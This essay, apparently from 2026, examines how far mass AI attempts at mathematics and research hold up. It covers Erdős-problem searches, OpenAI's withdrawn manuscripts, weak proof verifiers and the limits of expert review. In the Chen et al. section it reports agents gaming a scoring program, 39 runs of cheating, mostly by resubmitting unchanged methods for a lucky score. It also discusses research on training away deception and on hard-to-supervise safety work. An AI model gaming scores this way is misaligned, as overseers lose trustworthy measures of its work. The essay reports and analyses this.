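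### Nine valid proofs, four solved problems

Google DeepMind had run a similar search with AlphaProof Nexus, a system that looks for proofs in Lean. Its researchers announced in May 2026 that it had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem, as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. If each of the 353 problems cost $300, the search cost about $106,000, or about $12,000 per problem solved.

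The 2.5% success rate is close to Astra's 3%, but the problems were chosen differently. DeepMind's researchers used every Erdős statement that contributors to an open library had formalised, whereas Bloom chose his 68 for their interest and difficulty.

The nine successes were also worth less than the number suggests. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, they were nine formal statements belonging to seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and only four of the seven problems were clearly solved:

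- Problem 741 asks about the "density" of certain sets, a term with several meanings. The system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another. Under a third, it is still open.
- For problem 12, the system settled two of three parts.
- For problem 138, it proved only a variant. Bloom later put the main question on his list of 68.

### Aletheia's 700 problems

Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in English, so it could try problems that nobody had translated into Lean. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Its built-in verifier, which also works in English, picked out the answers that might be correct, and mathematicians graded those.

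| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems tried | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new results | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the 200 graded answers were fundamentally flawed, even though all of them had passed the verifier. The team did not have time to grade the 488 answers that the verifier had rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were correct.

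Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. This usually happened because Aletheia did not have the website's definitions and chose another valid meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős had misstated the problem, which made it too easy. Lean could have rejected the 137 flawed proofs without help from experts. It would have accepted the 50 misdirected ones if their formal statements had contained the same misreadings.

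Nine of the 13 remaining answers were not new. For five, Aletheia found a published solution that the website had not listed. For the other four, it apparently worked out a solution by itself, but the team later found one in the literature. One of these problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

Searching the literature and checking the intended meaning of each problem took longer than any other step. At one point the team counted nine new results, but the literature search reduced that to four, two of which solve only part of a problem. The team's experts thought none of the four would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

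Experts could disagree even about whether a proof was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051, which the team considers its most interesting result. Four accepted the answer, but one rejected it for describing an important step as standard without proving it. They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team published an answer from a later run instead.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia solved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. A system that tries every problem on a long list will find the neglected easy ones. This is useful, since no expert would want to search 700 problems for them, but it is weak evidence that more attempts can solve a hard problem.

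### OpenAI's results and the unreported failures

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to cryptography. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

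OpenAI described the ten advances as a selection. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but that the company had not disclosed how many there were or what they cost.

Epoch AI's benchmark shows how much this omission can matter. Astra's two successful attempts cost $465 together, and the whole run cost over 40 times as much. If Epoch AI had published only the successful attempts, readers might have thought that Astra could solve important open problems for a few hundred dollars each.

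Without a record of failures, ten successes could mean a success rate of 50% on 20 problems or 0.5% on 2,000. Even a list of the problems tried would not separate coverage from single-attempt accuracy, because a model that solved ten of 20 problems may have solved each at the first attempt or after hundreds of failures.

Harvey also reports Alpöge's claim that the publicly available Claude Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, without internet access and with only a generic prompt. If Alpöge is right, those results did not require OpenAI's unreleased model. But Fable was attempting problems that Astra had already solved, which removes most of the difficulty of choosing what to work on. When Epoch AI gave two versions of Fable a list of unsolved problems, neither version solved any.

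In September, OpenAI released a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Liu, a large swarm of agents produced it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The Lean proof has about 230,000 lines and covers equations with an added external force, not the unforced version of the prize problem. Mathematicians disputed the credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

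### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

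A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Other accounts credit outside experts.

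Mathematicians had read few of the 722 manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4%. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but expects some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

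More thorough checking has found more mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI proof-checking tool he and his colleagues use in their own work, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. A count of withdrawn papers therefore greatly understates how many proofs had faults.

Some of the AI results have held up. Nine mathematicians checked and explained OpenAI's disproof of the conjecture about distances. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Epoch AI also counts many of the October proofs as solutions to problems on Bloom's list.

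OpenAI did say how many problems the model had attempted for the October release, roughly 4,000 according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is not a success rate, because one family may contain solutions to several problems or only a partial solution to one. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems, and some of the published proofs may be wrong.

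Who chose the problems also matters, because a model that chooses its own questions can achieve a high success rate by choosing ones it can answer. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or ran against expert opinion, and that OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would let others judge how hard the whole set was and test later models on it.

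### False lemmas under a weak verifier

When several agents work together on a proof in English, a language model usually has to decide which partial results the others may rely on. Liu describes one such system, Danus, which he helped build. A main agent gives small problems to between three and nine workers. Whenever a worker claims to have proved a lemma, a fresh copy of a model checks the proof. If the model accepts the proof, the lemma goes into a shared record, and any worker can use it without rereading the proof.

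Researchers gave several systems a problem about matroids, which are structures that generalise independence in algebra. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress alone, and a simpler system with one author and one verifier failed in all three of its runs. Danus, with seven workers on GPT-5.5, solved the problem in about five days. This is evidence that organising many workers can help, but Danus also used far more time. The researchers also knew that a solution existed, because another mathematician had just proved the result.

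By the end, the shared record contained 3,157 accepted lemmas, of which the final proof used 499. With this many lemmas, even a small error rate could invalidate the proof. If 1% of the accepted lemmas were false, the record would contain about 32 false ones, and a proof that used 499 lemmas chosen at random would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 61%.

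Liu warns that when a system produces many lemmas, a weak verifier ruins the run. He compares the buildup of false lemmas to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with useless requests. In ordinary resampling, a false positive spoils one answer, but here other agents build on the false lemma. Agents may even prefer false lemmas, since a false claim can make a hard step look easy. Danus can remove a false lemma and everything that depends on it, but only after someone notices the mistake.

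More workers add both true and false lemmas faster, so the verifier has to improve as the team grows. OSVerify was an attempt at a better verifier, in which one agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real. The researchers compared it with simpler methods on proofs of lemmas from current mathematical research, and deliberately used a weak model, GPT-OSS-120B. They required each method to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs, then measured how many invalid ones it caught.

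| Method | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|
| One verdict from a judge model | 0% |
| Majority of 16 verdicts | 36% |
| OSVerify | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62% |

The single judge scored zero because it could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. Even the best version missed 38% of the invalid proofs, which would be far too many for a shared record of thousands of lemmas. Stronger models should do better, but they also miss errors repeatedly. Three leading AI systems checked an early draft of a number theory proof over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

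A better model can also make the team less dependent on its verifier. For GPT-6 Astra, Liu and his colleagues replaced Danus with Pharos, whose workers spend one or two hours on each lemma instead of about ten minutes. In a 20-hour run on a problem in algebraic geometry, Pharos accepted 273 lemmas and used four in the final proof. If 1% of the accepted lemmas were false, a proof that used four would have a 96% chance of avoiding them. However, longer lemmas are probably harder to check.

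## Evidence from work that has no automatic check

Mathematicians can translate a proof from English into Lean and let a computer check it. No similar check exists for whether a research question is worth asking, whether a paper deserves publication or whether anyone will use a new app. People have to judge such work themselves or wait to see how it turns out.

### Two studies of automated research

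In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two finished papers that were not yet public. Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about describing and controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when the data fed to a model that makes predictions from tables has changed in character. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' papers on their question as if reviewing for a conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

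Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for experiments. The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had drawn broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on tables tried several ways to detect a change, found that none worked well and argued that no such method could.

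A helper that saw only the paper reviewed each of the agents' drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, it made similar mistakes, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

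The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own preferred answers. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the agents' own reviewer had also rejected the papers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results from the same model. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

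The program ran three to five public benchmarks, calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each, and took the geometric mean. A method that closes 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 25%. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only the easiest one. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

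For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates quality. If random error has a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods will appear about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

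### Does measurability explain the difference?

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Verdict | The original authors' reviews | Benchmark scores |
| One attempt | A research paper, over six days | A training method, with about 30 minutes of training |
| Attempts | One main run per question | Roughly 150 methods per behaviour |
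| Standard | Acceptance at a leading conference | Better than the untrained model and than untested human ideas |

A better model cannot explain the difference, but almost any other factor in the table could. The first study had larger tasks and a higher standard, and it gave its agents far fewer attempts. If an agent had a 10% chance of writing an acceptable paper, two runs would both fail 81% of the time. A hundred runs would probably produce about ten acceptable papers, but an expert would have to find them, and grading each paper this carefully takes days.

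Being able to measure results therefore matters partly because it makes a large number of attempts practical. Chen and colleagues' agents could discard a bad method after half an hour without understanding why it was bad. Their starting point also hardly mattered, as they did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. In the other study, the agents' early choice of direction strongly affected the result, and they had no score they could use to judge which change would help.

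But the question about tables was partly measurable. Once someone has collected realistic data with known changes, a program can score how well a method detects them. The agents relied mostly on artificial changes, so they failed at designing the measurement as well as at finding a method. Chen and colleagues had designed the measurement for their own agents by choosing the behaviours and validating the benchmarks. To separate the effect of measurability from that of task size, an experimenter could give agents the question about tables with a good benchmark, or the alignment problems without any scores.

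A clear score also doesn't guarantee expert performance. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had models propose hundreds of ideas for two training problems and ran each idea automatically. On one problem, the search found a recipe that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting method and 68.8% for the best student on a Stanford course. On the other, it cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. Kirgis and colleagues list a later, larger search that reportedly beat the human baseline on a version of the second problem. In that case, more search, better models or both closed the gap, which is easier when every idea gets a score.

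### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Ideas are the easiest part of research to produce in large numbers. In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. They counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity to any earlier idea on the topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, and new ones became rarer as the model continued. The exact ratio depends on the 2024 model they used and on an arbitrary cut-off.

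A judge model then ranked the ideas, and experts compared the top ones with ideas from human researchers. The experts rated the AI ideas more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8, but they often disagreed with one another. When the researchers used half of the experts to sort ideas into the top and bottom quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best judge model agreed with the experts 53% of the time.

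*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether those first impressions held after the ideas were carried out. The study randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to experienced researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

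| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Initial and final scores were only weakly related in most cases, so picking the most promising proposals would have been a poor way to find the ones that would work.

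The method of selection may have contributed to the drop. A judge model had ranked the AI ideas highest among thousands, and a judge that rewards impressive descriptions will favour ideas that sound better than they are. The human ideas went through no comparable selection, and most participants had come up with theirs on the spot. The study did not test this explanation, which would require carrying out some low-ranked AI ideas as well.

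More recent models still produce a narrow range of ideas. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked nine models to propose a new idea from the same works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ones. The models' ideas less often aimed to explain a puzzling result or expose a failure. The instruction to look for gaps across the papers may explain some of this difference. The human ideas had also survived peer review, while the models' ideas were unfiltered.

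A model with a narrow range of ideas can still produce a good one, but it is harder to find. If the model proposes the useful kind of idea a fifth as often as people do, an operator needs five times as many samples and has to sort through them. An operator can also push a model away from its habits. When the alignment agents had to satisfy a judge of novelty, their winning methods became more unusual and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In wider tests of behaviour, the unusual method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

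In the 2026 study with automatic execution, Si, Yang and colleagues found that building on earlier results worked much better than sampling the same number of ideas independently, but only one of three models kept improving throughout the search. The researchers also trained a model with the measured results as its reward. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. A research programme may need only one excellent idea, so a better average can be less useful than it seems.

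### A thousand candidates and one reader

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 research proposals, of which 10 are good, and an expert has time to read 20. If the expert reads 20 at random, they will find 0.2 good ones on average, and four times out of five they will find none.

A judge model could filter the proposals first. If it passes 80% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, it passes 8 good and 99 bad, or 107 in all. The expert reads 20 of these and finds, on average,

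20 × 8 / 107 ≈ 1.5

good ones. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time, except in the row that combines two changes.

| Change | Good proposals the expert reads, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| 10,000 proposals, 100 of them good | 1.5 |
| Filter passes all the good proposals | 1.8 |
| Filter passes 1% of the bad proposals | About 8 |
| Filter passes 1% of the bad, and 10,000 proposals | 8.9 |
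| Twice as many of the 1,000 proposals are good | 2.8 |
| Ten times as many of the 1,000 proposals are good | 9.4 |
| Expert reads 40 | 3.0 |

Generating ten times as many proposals makes no difference, because the filter passes ten times as many good and bad proposals and the expert still reads only 20. About 190 proposals would have been enough to give the expert 20 to read. Beyond that, only a better filter, a better generator or more reading helps. Making the filter pass a tenth as many bad proposals helps nearly as much as making the generator ten times better, as we would expect from the formula for resampling until a test passes.

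If a filter ranks the proposals, generating more of them can help somewhat, because the expert can read just the highest-ranked ones, as long as the filter is reliable among those.

Real filters may be much weaker than the one in the example. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the best judge model performed about as well as a filter that passes 53% of good proposals and 47% of bad ones. Such a filter would raise the expert's average only from 0.2 to 0.23. Current judge models are stronger, but nobody has a recent figure for the same task.

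The expert also makes mistakes. If they recognise 70% of the good proposals and wrongly approve 10% of the bad ones, they will approve about one good proposal and nearly two bad ones among the 20 they read. Duplicates make things worse, since the ten good proposals may be ten versions of the same idea.

### More software, but not more use

Software companies have run into the same limit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work alone. With all three, developers saved 180% more changes to their code than similar developers had a year earlier, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

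Demirer and colleagues attribute the falling percentages to the stages of production that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. If A is the AI-made input, H is human effort and both have equal weight, this elasticity gives

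output = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With both inputs starting at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%, because H stays the same. Doubling both inputs doubles output. The equal weights are only an illustration, but with H fixed, output has a ceiling for any weights as long as some human effort is necessary.

The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A growing share of new apps attracted almost nobody. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. People also have limited time for apps, so flat total use does not prove that the new ones are worthless. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use,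 where much of the benefit might be.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' preferred estimate of the increase due to AI use itself is 1.46 times.

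The number of pull requests across the company had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, much like the expert who can read only 20 proposals. People handled some of the extra pull requests by approving more without comment, but automatic AI review handled most of them.

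| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| With an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers undid changes about as often as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many repairs. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews may have been catching little. These measures could also miss some damage, such as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues checked that developers had not split their work into smaller pieces, but they did not measure how much the added code was worth.

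### Substitutes for an automatic check

An organisation that wants to use large numbers of attempts on such work has four main options.

**Formalising the question** means replacing it with something a program can score, as Chen and colleagues did with deception. People make the difficult judgements once, when they choose the measures, which can then be applied to any number of candidates. But the measures may leave out what matters. Gains that agents made on a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so the researchers used several and kept one hidden. Formalising also works only for problems that someone has already described. Chen and colleagues note that an unknown type of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so agents have nothing to work towards.

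**Written rubrics** let a judge model apply human criteria to more candidates than people could read. They improved small models' answers to medical and scientific questions, where an expert could list the necessary points in advance. A rubric for original research is harder to write. The reviewers of research ideas had detailed explanations of every criterion and still agreed little more often than chance. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the NeurIPS review form, which helped the reviewing model find serious faults, but the model still gave them too little weight. It listed the use of hand-picked data alongside many minor complaints, and it usually gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

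**Expert review** can respond to things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but it is slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers could once treat polished prose as a sign of months of work, but generated text now lets any submission have it. In the example of the 1,000 proposals, a filter based on good writing would pass nearly all the bad ones. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing.

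AI reviewers can add to what human experts notice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals and judged that 82% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI. In a survey, 54% of respondents found the reviews useful, and 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

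**Waiting for outcomes** avoids relying on anyone's first impression, and it revealed a weakness in AI research ideas that expert readers had missed. It also takes the most work. At 103 hours each, trying out 200 distinct ideas would take about ten years of full-time work. Outcomes can also mislead, since an app may fail because nobody heard of it. Waiting is practical on a large scale only when each trial is short, cheap and easy to score, in which case the outcome is itself an automatic check.

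### Is judging easier than producing?

If recognising good work is much easier than doing it, a model could make up for weak attempts by producing many and picking out the best. Recognition is likely to be easier in many fields. Checking a completed sudoku takes less effort than solving one, and most computer scientists believe that, for a large class of problems, finding a solution is inherently slower than checking one. People can also recognise a name they could not recall, or prefer a good novel to a bad one without being able to write either.

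Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested the idea on factual knowledge. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and checked after each round whether the models could state the fact and whether they could tell a right answer from a wrong one. In all four model families, the models learned to judge answers before they could state the facts, and they retained that ability better when they later learned unrelated facts. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models stated the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct, so they would be poor at filtering out outdated claims.

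The research agents provide some evidence for the same gap in harder work. They could not write an acceptable paper, but their reviewing model could identify the drafts as bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this evidence is limited because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To help choose among a thousand papers, a reviewer would also have to accept the good ones.

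Finding a flaw is also easier than estimating value. A reviewer needs only one serious error to reject a proof or an experiment, and can show that error to others. To approve a research direction, the reviewer has to predict what will happen if people spend months on it. The proposal doesn't contain that answer, so reading it more carefully may not help. In the study of research ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones by more than a point out of 10. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored 0.7 points lower than the human ones.

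Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a related argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They think safety research includes many vaguely defined tasks where people struggle to supervise an AI's work. The output could look convincing but contain important errors that both human researchers and AI agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that a new system was safe when it was not. Generating more research would not help, because the same errors could pass the same reviewers each time.

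The case that judging is easy is even weaker for strategy. An expert can spot a plan that relies on a false claim or would run out of money. But choosing between two plans without such faults requires predicting how rivals, voters or markets will respond, and that is much of what makes a good plan hard to write. A government also can't conduct the same negotiation twice, as a research group can try several ideas and compare the results. None of these studies tested models on choosing strategies. The closest evidence comes from research ideas, where expert readers made poor predictions even about projects that took only a hundred hours.
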